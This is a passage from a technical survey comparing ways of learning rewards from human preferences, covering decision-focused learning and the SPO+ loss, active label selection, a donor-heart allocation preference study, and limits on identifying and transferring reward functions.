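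Jourdan and Degenne (2022), in *Choosing Answers in ε-Best-Answer Identification for Linear Bandits*, measured how many samples an algorithm saves by accepting a near-best option. In their deliberately hard problem, the two best options differed by about 0.0005 points and the tolerance was 0.05. Algorithms that had to find the best option needed on average 545 times as many samples as the same algorithms with a stopping rule that accepted either of the two.

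They also found that a learner shouldn't always try to confirm the option that looks best, because another option within ε of the best may be easier to verify. Choosing the option with the strongest evidence instead reduced samples by about 8% on the hard problem.

A learner that needs a complete ranking can also use a tolerance, leaving a pair unordered once the difference between its values is certain to be below ε. It then treats near-ties the same way as a learner that only needs a good response, but it still has to order options that are out of contention. If three responses are worth 1, 0.2 and 0 and ε is 0.1, the ranking learner has to separate the last two, while the other learner can stop once it has found the first.

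### Large policy sets and unknown environments

These methods compare policies from a list, which is enormous in realistic problems. Even 20 states and four actions give about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. This hardly affects the number of questions, which grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but the learner can't check every policy to find the hardest rival. Jourdan and Degenne's method for picking an option to verify has the same problem, and becomes impossible if the options form a continuous range.

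The formula also assumes that the learner knows how often each policy visits each state. Narang and colleagues showed that having to learn these frequencies can greatly increase the number of runs needed. In their example, two policies behave identically except in two rare states, which the learner reaches with a total probability of at most 3ε. One policy acts well in the first rare state and the other in the second, so the better policy depends on how often each state occurs. A calculation based only on the differences between the policies gives a difficulty of at most 15, however small ε is. But any reliable method needs at least (1/ε) · log(1/(2.4δ)) runs. With ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 2,120 runs, compared with about 32 for a difficulty of 15.

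Their remedy is to learn how one reference policy behaves and then estimate only how each other policy differs from it. If the learner's actions don't affect which situations arise, estimating the differences alone is enough. In reward learning, the robot often does the extra work, but it takes human time when someone has to supervise or judge each run.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses a case where both the rewards and the environment are unknown. The learner uses an existing set of comparisons to form a posterior over both. It then picks two policies by Thompson sampling, runs each once and asks a person which run was better. After K comparisons, it outputs the best policy for the most probable rewards and environment.

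For S states, A actions, runs of H steps and K comparisons, the final policy's regret is provably at most of the order of √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound grows with the size of the whole environment, including states that don't affect the decision, so it can't be used to work out how many comparisons a learner saves by ignoring those states. In two standard simulated tasks, a practical version of the method had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, though one of those did not use the existing comparisons.

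### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

Fiez and colleagues' formula assumes that a person's errors are independent, so asking four times as often halves the typical error. But people also make consistent mistakes. If someone always overrates the apple, asking more often will only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

Agnihotri and colleagues build this into their model, in which each rater has a single, slightly wrong version of the reward function and uses it for every comparison. Suppose a rater's estimate of each of the ten rewards in the earlier example is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the difference between the two rewards that matter then has a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a 24% chance that the error reverses the 0.5-point gap between them. Asking the same rater more questions cannot reduce this risk.

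Their regret bound nevertheless falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, even when the rater is poorly informed. This is hard to reconcile with the rater model, since unlimited answers from one person would reveal only that person's version of the rewards. In their simulations, regret was lower when the rater was better informed. The comparison with earlier algorithms used a rater whose errors had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so it hardly tested the effect of consistent mistakes.

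Dividing the questions among several people can help. If ten equally informed raters make independent mistakes and each gives enough answers, averaging their views would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong policy from 24% to about 1%. Averaging would not help with a mistake they all share, such as misreading the same unclear instructions.

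## The precedent of training predictions for the decisions they serve

Operations researchers, who plan things such as delivery routes and stock levels, face a similar choice between accurate estimates and good decisions. Their usual method is predict-then-optimise. A delivery company, for example, trains a model to predict travel times from the weather and the time of day, then gives the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the cheapest plan. The company normally trains the model to minimise squared error, regardless of how the solver will use the predictions.

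A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse plan. Suppose two routes truly cost 10 and 12.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Chosen route | True cost | Loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11 | 1.6 | Second | 12 | 2 |
| 4 and 20 | 50 | First | 10 | 0 |

The first forecast is nearly right about both routes but ranks them in the wrong order, while the second is far off for both but ranks them correctly. Decision-focused learning trains the model to reduce the loss in the last column instead of the squared error.

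### A loss that measures the decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, gave this loss a general definition. Let c be the list of true costs and ĉ the forecast. A plan w is a list with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for each road it doesn't, so its cost is c · w. If w*(c) is the cheapest plan under costs c, the decision loss is:

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

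This is regret, with costs in place of rewards. It is hard to use for training because most models learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments in whatever direction reduces the loss. With the forecast of 11.5 and 11, lowering the first number leaves the loss at 2 until that number falls below 11, when the loss drops to 0. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for improvement.

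Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the decision loss with an upper bound called SPO+. To derive it, they defined z(c) as the lowest cost of any plan under c.

1. The chosen plan w*(ĉ) has a predicted cost of z(ĉ). Subtracting twice its predicted cost and adding 2z(ĉ) therefore leaves the decision loss unchanged, at (c − 2ĉ) · w*(ĉ) + 2z(ĉ) − z(c).
2. The plan w*(ĉ) jumps as the forecast changes. Replacing the first term with its maximum over all possible plans removes the jump and can only raise the total.
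3. No plan has a predicted cost below z(ĉ), so z(ĉ) is at most ĉ · w*(c), the predicted cost of the truly best plan. Making this substitution can only raise the total again.

The result is:

ℓ₊(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ) · w + 2ĉ · w*(c) − z(c)

SPO+ is convex in the forecast, so any local minimum over forecasts is also a global minimum. For the two routes, the loss simplifies to the larger of 0 and 2 − 2d, where d is the predicted cost of the second route minus that of the first. The forecast of 11.5 and 11 has a loss of 3, and gradient descent lowers the first predicted cost and raises the second until d reaches 1. The forecast of 4 and 20 has a loss of 0.

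Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu, 2021) adds bounds showing that when SPO+ is close to its minimum, the decision loss is too. Training still requires running the solver repeatedly, which *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes as the core bottleneck.

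### Differentiating through the solver

Another approach is to smooth the solver's choice so that the decision loss has a gradient. For example, the learner could take the first route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)). When the forecasts are 11.5 and 11, it takes the first route 38% of the time and loses 1.24 on average. Lowering the first number now reduces the loss slightly, so training can make progress.

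This works poorly when a forecast is badly wrong. If the forecast were 20 and 4, changing either number by one point would change the average loss by less than a millionth. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, report that training is often unstable even with exact gradients, because the loss is flat in some places and steep in others. To fix this, they mix in the gradient of the ordinary prediction error and reduce its weight as training goes on.

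*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a sequential example from SAHELI, a five-year maternal and child health project that aimed to keep participants listening to health messages. A model predicts the probabilities of changes in each participant's listening with and without an intervention. A formula turns these probabilities into a Whittle index, which scores how worthwhile it is to intervene with that person now. The researchers made every step differentiable and used past records to estimate how well the resulting policy would have performed. They could then use the chain rule to calculate how changes in the model's parameters would affect that estimate.

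Researchers have developed many other variants, some of which don't use gradients. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on seven problems.

### Buying labels only where the plan could change

All these methods need training examples labeled with known costs, and those labels can be expensive to obtain. A retailer that sets personalized prices, for example, might have to survey customers to estimate how likely they are to buy at each price. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for choosing which examples to label. This is the closest counterpart in this field to choosing preference queries.

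Their learner receives a stream of cases, such as customers, and predicts the costs for each. It requests a label only if the prediction is close to a point where the best plan changes. The measure of closeness is the distance to degeneracy:

ν(ĉ) = min over other plans w of [ĉ · w − ĉ · w*(ĉ)] / ‖w − w*(ĉ)‖

The numerator is the extra cost of a rival plan under the forecast. Dividing it by the distance between the two plans gives the smallest change in the forecast that would make them tie. For two routes, this change is the predicted gap divided by √2. It is 0.35 when the forecast is 11.5 and 11, and 11.3 when the forecast is 4 and 20. With a threshold of 1, the learner would request a label only in the first case.

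If a forecast's error is smaller than its distance to degeneracy, the plan based on it must be right. The forecast of 4 and 20 is off by 6 and 8, a straight-line distance of 10. This is less than its distance to degeneracy, 11.3, so the forecast leads to the right route despite its large error.

The full method has four steps:

1. Label every case in a warm-up period and fit a first model.
2. Process new cases in batches, each twice as large as the last, and request a label only when ν(ĉ) is below a threshold b.
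3. At the end of each batch, refit the model and discard candidate models that fit the new labels clearly worse than the best one.
4. Set b for the next batch. For a batch of m cases, b is roughly proportional to 1/m^(1/4), so it shrinks as the batches grow.

How many labels this saves depends on how many cases are close calls. Suppose the probability that the best model's forecast lies within r of a forecast that would change the plan is at most proportional to r^κ. For κ below 4, Liu, Grigas and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of T^(1−κ/4) labels on average for T cases, beyond the warm-up. With high probability, its excess decision loss is at most of the order of 1/√T, and smaller if κ is above 2. This guarantee is of the same order as the one for a learner that labels every case. With κ = 2 and 10,000 cases, the learner needs on the order of 100 labels, ignoring constants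 and logarithms.

The proof assumes that the learner can minimise the decision loss exactly, which is rarely practical, and that models with nearly the lowest loss make predictions close to those of a best model. For SPO+ and squared error, the researchers prove a reduction in labels only for linear models under further conditions. In one constructed example with SPO+, their method needs at most 54,461 labels, whereas labelling cases at random needs more than 2.6 million. However, the learner must search about 537 million cases to find the ones worth labelling.

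They also ran simulations comparing their method with ordinary training on the same number of randomly chosen labels. The table shows how many times higher the average regret was with random labels than with their method.

| Problem | Could the model represent the true costs? | Trained with SPO+ | Trained with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 3 × 3 grid | Yes | 108 | 5.2 |
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 grid | Yes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
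| Personalised pricing | No | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The 108-fold gain comes from a setting that suits the method, since 97% of the cases had a clear best route. The pricing result for squared error shows no clear advantage either way, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1.5. Regret on the pricing task was also much higher with squared-error training (2.5 to 3.1) than with SPO+ (0.02 to 0.16), though squared-error training used only about 290 labels instead of 1,050.

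One weakness is that the rule accounts for whether the plan might change but not for how much worse a wrong plan would be. As the threshold shrinks, the labels go to closer and closer decisions, where mistakes matter least. Zhao and Jun's method for preference data also uses most of its questions on near-ties.

*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses labels without running the solver. Doubling every cost leaves the best plan unchanged, so the method ignores the size of the predictions and measures how much candidate models differ in direction, meaning the costs relative to one another. Predicted costs of (10, 12) and (20, 24) for two routes differ greatly in size but not in direction, and both lead to the first route. Predictions of (10, 11) and (11, 10) are much closer together but lead to different routes. Wan and colleagues prove that their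 method can stop earlier than methods based on prediction uncertainty alone. However, direction is only a rough guide, because predictions of (1, 100) and (50, 100) differ far more in direction than (10, 11) and (11, 10) but both lead to the first route.

A learner may also be able to measure only some of the costs. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) identifies which combinations of costs determine the best plan and gives an algorithm that finds the smallest or cheapest sufficient set of measurements. For example, to choose between two routes, it is enough to measure the difference between their costs. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) studies a similar question, assuming that measurements have no error, which is rarely true of human answers.

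### When training for the decision pays

If the model can represent the true relationship between the features and the costs, ordinary estimation can lead to better decisions than training for the decision. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) proved this for problems with linear costs in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, comparing least squares with choosing the model whose decisions would have cost least on the training data.

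Without any limit on the number of close calls, both methods have regret bounds that shrink roughly as 1/√n with n examples. The bounds differ once close calls are limited. Suppose the probability that the best plan beats the next best by less than δ is at most proportional to δ^α. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds are then of the order of:

Ordinary estimation: n^(−(1+α)/2)

Training for the decision: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

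In many problems α is 1, so the rates are 1/n and 1/n^(2/3). A hundred times as much data cuts the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of about 22. In a simple simulation with α = 1, regret fell as n^(−1.02) and n^(−0.67), close to these predictions. The faster rate also requires that models with a small average error have a small error in almost every case.

Ordinary estimation does better because it uses more of the data. In the simulation, the learner had to find the threshold at which the best decision changed. Training for the decision can't distinguish two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring examples, because both give the same decisions on all the training data. Least squares uses the size of every outcome, so it can distinguish them.

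*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for smooth nonlinear problems. With a correct model and enough data, fitting the model by maximum likelihood does at least as well as fitting it for the decision, and is no more likely to exceed any given level of regret. Both methods' regret shrinks as 1/n, so the difference is in the constant. Regret in these problems is roughly a squared error in the model's parameters, which maximum likelihood estimates most precisely in large samples.

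The ranking reverses if the model is wrong. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 examples of two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single feature. Least squares fits a straight line to each road's costs. The lines follow the data closely but cross at the wrong value of the feature, so the learner takes the wrong road for many values. When the lines are trained on the decision loss instead, they fit the data poorly, but the learner takes the right road in all 20 examples because the lines cross in the right place.

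Real models usually fall somewhere between these cases. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that training for the decision reduces the two largest terms of regret when the model is wrong, but ordinary estimation can still do better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between systematic error and sensitivity to the particular sample. It also finds that some model errors do not affect the decision.

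When a model is too simple, making it more flexible may help more than training it for the decision. Hu and colleagues tested this on a grid of 40 roads, using SPO+ because minimising the decision loss exactly was infeasible. Least squares did better with the correct model, and SPO+ did better with a linear model that was too simple, though its regret could still be high. With a flexible model, least squares again did better than SPO+, and only slightly worse than it had with the correct model. However, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a flexible standard method, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear. The best choice seems to depend on the flexible method and the problem.

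Hu and colleagues add that accurate predictions remain useful if the available plans change. If a third route opens with a known cost of 9, the forecast of 11.5 and 11 leads to that route, which is the best. The forecast of 4 and 20 still leads to the first route, whose true cost is 1 higher.

These comparisons concern how to fit a model to existing data, so they aren't evidence against choosing data with the decision in mind. In the shortest-path simulations of Liu, Grigas and colleagues, requesting labels where a small change in the prediction would change the chosen path reduced regret even though the model was correctly specified and trained with ordinary squared error. A reward learner can also update its beliefs in the usual way while choosing queries for their effect on the decision, as Information Directed Reward Learning does.

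### How far the parallel with reward learning goes

The mathematics carries over directly because a policy's visitation frequencies correspond to a plan, and the rewards correspond to costs with the sign reversed. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) approaches Markov decision processes through these frequencies, also called occupancy measures. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) also recommends the idea for collecting human preferences. When judgements are expensive, it advises developers to favour prompts for which plausible models lead to different decisions, not just different scores.

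The guarantees are harder to transfer to preference learning. In the work on buying labels, a label is a noisy measurement of every cost in a case, and the noise averages to zero. A person comparing two behaviours reveals only which one they prefer, and may make the same mistake every time. The learner never observes the true reward function, so it can't calculate the decision loss of its past predictions. It has to average regret over its posterior instead, as methods based on expected value of information do. A reward model that omits something people care about is also a wrong model in the sense used above.

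The learner's plan can also affect which questions it can ask. The label-buying guarantee assumes that new cases arrive from the same distribution whatever the learner decides. But a robot that shows people clips of its own behaviour can ask only about the places its policies reach, so a poor early policy can prevent the robot from asking the questions that would improve it. Liu's tutorial notes that most theory in this field covers single decisions, and lists decisions over several periods as an open direction.

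A related idea applies to learning how the environment works. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a learner with limited capacity should model only what matters for planning. Planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state s as the next reward plus the discounted value v of the state s′ that follows:

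New v(s) = the expected value of r + γ · v(s′)

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states if they give the same updates for all of them. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and their values are 4 and 6. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 gives the same update, although its prediction is never right. If the value of A fell to 0, the correct average would be 3, but this model would still give 5. Whether two models are equivalent therefore depends on which policies and functions the designer includes, and larger sets leave fewer acceptable models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites value-aware model learning as an earlier version of the idea, and Grimm argues that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

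## The case for learning the whole reward

Targeted queries give a learner the information it needs for one decision. When the options change or a related decision comes up, the learner may have to query the same people again. A learner that has learned the whole reward function can compute a new policy without further queries. It can also combine one person's rewards with another's, and people can inspect what it has learned.

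Ng and Russell gave an early version of this argument in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them as saying that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". In the food puzzle, the robot's policy might include turning left on a certain square. If someone moves a wall, turning left may no longer lead to a good meal, and the policy contains no information about what else the person would like. The person's tastes haven't changed, so a robot that knows those tastes can plan a new route.

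### Asking about the results of a whole system

Zilberstein and colleagues make this case for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States, where the current rules are under review. In earlier projects, researchers often asked people which of two patients should get an organ, or whether blood type should count for more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may want the system to save as many years of life as possible without knowing which ranking of patients would achieve that.

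Their queries are about six results of the whole system:

- the years of life gained per donor heart
- the one-year survival rate of waiting patients who don't get a transplant
- the share of waiting patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

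An outcome profile x is a list of six numbers, each rescaled so that higher is always better. A person's utility for x, which serves as the reward, is the weighted sum w · x.

The learner can use any list of six non-negative numbers with a Euclidean length of 1 as a hypothetical profile in its queries, whether or not a policy could produce it. The results that policies can achieve depend on the supply of donors, the patients on the waiting list and medical practice, all of which change.

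### Why a regret bound does not carry over

A learner can guarantee zero regret without learning anything about the person's values. Suppose there are two objectives, survival and fairness, with unknown nonnegative weights that sum to 1. One available policy scores 0.8 on survival and 0.6 on fairness, and the other scores 0.5 on both. The first is better whatever the weights are, so the learner can choose it with zero regret and no queries.

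A year later, one available policy scores 0.9 on survival and 0.4 on fairness, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.8. The first is now better by 0.3 if only survival matters and worse by 0.4 if only fairness matters. The earlier guarantee doesn't help, but a learner that already knew the weight on survival was about 0.7 could choose the first policy immediately.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the learned weights are within a distance ε of the true ones, the estimated utility of any profile of length 1 is off by at most ε. The profile that looks best under the learned weights on any list is therefore at most 2ε worse than the true best. For longer profiles, the limit grows in proportion to their length.

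They also show that minimax regret gives the same kind of guarantee if the options include every hypothetical profile. Let u be the true weights and û the learned ones, both rescaled to length 1. The best profile under û is then û itself, and its regret is:

1 − û · u = ½ ‖û − u‖²

The learner can bring this regret to zero only by learning the weights exactly. The disagreement is therefore more about which options the learner should prepare for than about which criterion to use.

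### Cutting planes, then sieving

The method first narrows down the possible weights by asking a person to compare profiles. It keeps the set of all weights that fit the answers so far and finds a central point away from the set's edges. It then constructs two profiles that would be equally good under the central weights and that differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. The person's choice rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the centre. If the person says the choice is too close to call, only weights near the plane remain.

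These cuts work quickly at first but can stall, and no formula gives an upper limit on how many the learner will need. After 30 queries, the method therefore switches to sieving, which has such a limit. Sieving covers the range of possible profiles with a fine grid, which had millions of points in the heart study. A person's favourite profile of length 1 points in the same direction as their weights, so finding it also reveals the weights.

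In each round of sieving, the person sorts a small random sample of profiles by comparing pairs. The learner then discards every profile that the ordering proves to be no better than the top one. For example, someone who prefers one profile to a second must also prefer it to any profile beyond the second on the line through both. Each round removes at least half of the remaining profiles on average. The planes from the first phase let the learner discard many more before and during the sieving.

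Zilberstein and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated people with random weights. It needed fewer queries than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret on their own. It needed about as many as a method from *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), but had 30% less error when the answers were noisy. Still, when random errors of up to 0.1 affected the comparisons, the learned weights were off by as much as about 0.35, seven times the target of 0.05.

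### What the participants' answers produced

In the study with real people, 26 participants finished after an average of 39.8 queries (range 17 to 74), and 22 gave up after an average of 8.3. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates, so the weights may not represent those of patients or the public.

Each participant then answered ten random test queries. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call. Most wrong predictions were for profiles of similar value. But about 6% of the clear preferences contradicted the weights by more than 0.1, which an error of 0.05 in the weights could not explain. Some participants must have answered inconsistently or had values that don't fit a weighted sum.

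To look for a better model, the researchers gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best language model correctly predicted 79.2% of the test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference was only four answers out of 130, but the result gives no sign that a more flexible model would help.

They averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result, using records from January to March 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year. The table compares this policy with the current one, with always choosing the patient who would gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight.

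| | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

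The rise from 0.66 to 0.95 is large, but the simple rule of maximising life years achieves about 92% of it without asking anyone about their preferences. The learned weights mainly added fairness, with little loss of life years. The comparison also scores every policy with the same weights used to train the optimised policy, so it can't show whether those weights are right.

The stronger argument for the method is that others can reuse the weights. If ten targeted queries per person were enough for each decision, 40 reusable ones would save time from the fifth decision onwards, as long as people's values stayed the same.

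### Combining and inspecting rewards

Finding a good compromise requires knowing more than everyone's favourite option. Suppose one person values policies A, B and C at 10, 0 and 9, and another values them at 0, 10 and 9. Policy C has the highest total, but asking each person only for a favourite would not reveal that both value C highly.

When each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, optimizing for the average of their weights gives the policy that is best for the group on average. The accuracy guarantee also holds for the group, because if each person's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average estimate is within ε of the true average.

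However, the average depends on how the learner scales each person's weights. Suppose one person cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and fairness. If each person's weights sum to 1, survival gets 75% of the average weight. If each person's weights have a Euclidean length of 1, it gets 71%. Asking people more comparisons can't settle which scale is right, because rescaling someone's weights changes none of their answers. Zilberstein and colleagues note that aggregation requires a common scale and that other aggregation rules are possible, including ones designed for fairness.

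Weights are also easy to inspect. In the heart study, life years had an average weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28 and travel distance 0.04. A surgeon who thinks distance matters more can object to that number before anyone adopts a policy. The optimised policy relies on a neural network, which would be much harder to check. The weights also show where people disagree. The weight for survival had a standard deviation of 0.20 around its average of 0.28, so opinions on it differed widely.

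### The cost of assuming a simple form

Forty queries were enough only because the learner assumed a weighted sum of the objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such an assumption the task can be hopeless, even if the learner knows that having more of any objective is never worse.

The proof uses hypothetical people who are each satisfied only by certain combinations of half the objectives. To satisfy two people, the learner has to find a combination that both accept, or establish that there is none. The information needed is proportional to the number of possible combinations. There are 20 combinations for six objectives, 184,756 for 20 objectives, and about 138 billion for 40 objectives.

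This result is about finding the best outcome, which takes no more information than learning the whole utility function. It therefore also limits a learner that asks only decision-relevant queries, if every profile is a real option. But such a learner can avoid the problem when the list of options is short. If a person's preferences are consistent, finding their favourite among 100 policies takes 99 error-free comparisons, whatever form those preferences take. A learner that must work for every future list has to assume something about the form of the preferences.

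When the reward is a weighted sum of d attributes, the number of queries grows much more slowly. The learner has to tell apart roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights, and Q queries with three possible answers each can distinguish at most 3^Q of them. It therefore needs at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) queries. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 queries for six attributes and ε = 0.05, and about 30 for twelve. The upper limit that Zilberstein and colleagues prove for their method grows roughly with d², so doubling the number of attributes about quadruples it. The method of Ge and colleagues has an upper limit on the order of d · log(d/ε), which is close to the minimum.

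The learner must also be free to choose its queries. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner given only comparisons from a fixed source can often predict further answers but not recover the weights, even if the answers contain no errors. Letting the learner ask about hypothetical profiles removes this obstacle, though people may find it hard to judge outcomes that no real system could produce.

### What no answer can reveal

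Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. In the table, potential shaping is the change Ng, Harada and Russell described, which adds terms to the reward that cancel over a run except at the start.

| Unlimited data about | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
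| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps the learner can never reach; potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete runs | The same, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| The probability of each action, for a person who makes Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action |
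| Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Errors can make answers more informative here. If the learner already knows how reliable the person is, it can use how often they make mistakes to estimate how close the options are.

"The whole reward" can therefore only mean the reward up to changes that would not alter the answers. Most of these changes don't affect which policy is best in the same environment, but they can affect other uses of the reward. In the heart study, for example, adding one point to the utility of every outcome would change nobody's preferences, but it would raise the current policy's share of the hindsight utility from 0.66 to 0.89.

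A difference between reward functions that has no effect in one environment can also matter in another. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B average 5, as do rewards of −990 and 1,000, so a person would act the same way under both. If the action always led to A in a new environment, it would be worth 10 under the first reward function and −990 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on an action's result, data that leave this ambiguity do not constrain the action's learned value wherever its outcome probabilities change in the new environment. Asking the person to compare reaching A with reaching B would distinguish the two reward functions, so the choice of query affects whether the learned reward transfers.

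### Carrying a reward into a new environment

Ng and Russell's claim therefore holds for the true reward but not for every reward that fits the data. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues studied this problem in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021) for a learner that watches an expert who never makes mistakes. The expert's choice reveals which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Suppose an expert walks to an apple instead of a piece of corn worth 5 points. The apple could be worth 6 or 10. If a new layout deducts 3 more points for walking to the apple, the expert would switch to the corn when the apple is worth 6 but not when it is worth 10.

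Metelli and colleagues had to rule out the problem by assuming that every reward that fits the expert's behaviour in the old environment also fits the expert's behaviour in the new one. They mention that the learner could avoid this assumption by watching the expert in several environments, or by relying on a model in which the expert's mistakes reveal how much worse the other actions are.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward recovered from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any other dynamics. A reward recovered from a single environment transfers only to small changes in the dynamics.

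Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The other never shrinks, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. If a wall blocks the pear in all of them, the robot won't learn what the pear is worth from more demonstrations. In their tests, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, while rewards learned across several transferred better.

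The most informative environment can be one in which no choice matters. Given a set of random mazes, the learner often chose ones in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the non-goal squares had the same value. A learner that valued queries only by their effect on behaviour in the maze being queried would never have made such a query.

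A more cautious approach is to allow for every reward that still fits the data. There are infinitely many of these, so no algorithm can list them all (*Reward Compatibility*, 2025). In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead measure how much harm the ambiguity could do in a given application and choose the result that has the best worst case across the remaining rewards. This requires naming the application, which learning the whole reward was meant to avoid.

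Small errors in the reward can also add up. If every reward is off by at most e, each policy's return is off by at most e/(1 − γ), so the learner's policy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the loss is at most 2. Metelli and colleagues show that the errors that matter are in states that the best policy or the learner's policy visits often in the new environment. Their learner is given that environment in advance and uses it to decide where to sample. Even a learner designed for transfer can therefore make fewer queries if the environment where the reward will be used is known in advance.

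### When the reward is the object of study

Sometimes there is no policy to choose. Bajgar and colleagues give the examples of researchers who want to understand what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. Expected value of information cannot rank queries in these cases, since no answer can improve a decision. Bajgar and colleagues offer Reward-EIG for them instead, which targets information about the reward itself.

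A robot that knows left is better than right at some junction has no reason to ask about it again, but a biologist may still want to know how much better it is, because the strength of the preference is part of the finding.

Reward changes that don't affect behavior are also a more serious problem for the biologist. A mouse that values only the water at the end of a maze can behave exactly like one that also enjoys each step towards the water and dislikes each step away. If the two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, a robot could use either one to find the water, but they are different accounts of what the mouse wants.

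## The case for learning the reward up to behaviour in named settings

Ellis and colleagues take a middle position between learning for a single decision and learning the whole reward. The designer names the settings and the kind of behaviour that matter, and the learner treats reward functions as the same if they lead to the same behaviour of that kind in those settings.

### Choosing queries that make the candidates agree

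In Ellis and colleagues' method, the designer supplies a measure f(r, r′) of how similar two reward functions are. The aim is to bring the learned reward as close as possible to the true one. Because the learner doesn't know the true reward, it uses a second draw from the posterior in its place. It asks the query after which two random draws, r and r′, should be most similar on average.

Calculating this directly would require a new posterior for every possible answer to every query. Bayes' rule avoids the work. An answer y multiplies the probability of r by P(y | r)/P(y) and the probability of r′ by P(y | r′)/P(y), and the answer itself occurs with probability P(y). One P(y) cancels, which leaves:

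Score(q) = Σ E[P(y | r) · P(y | r′) · f(r, r′)] / P(y)

The sum is over the possible answers, and the expectation is over pairs of reward functions drawn from the current posterior. The learner can therefore draw 100 reward functions once, calculate f for all 4,950 pairs, and reuse the results for every query.

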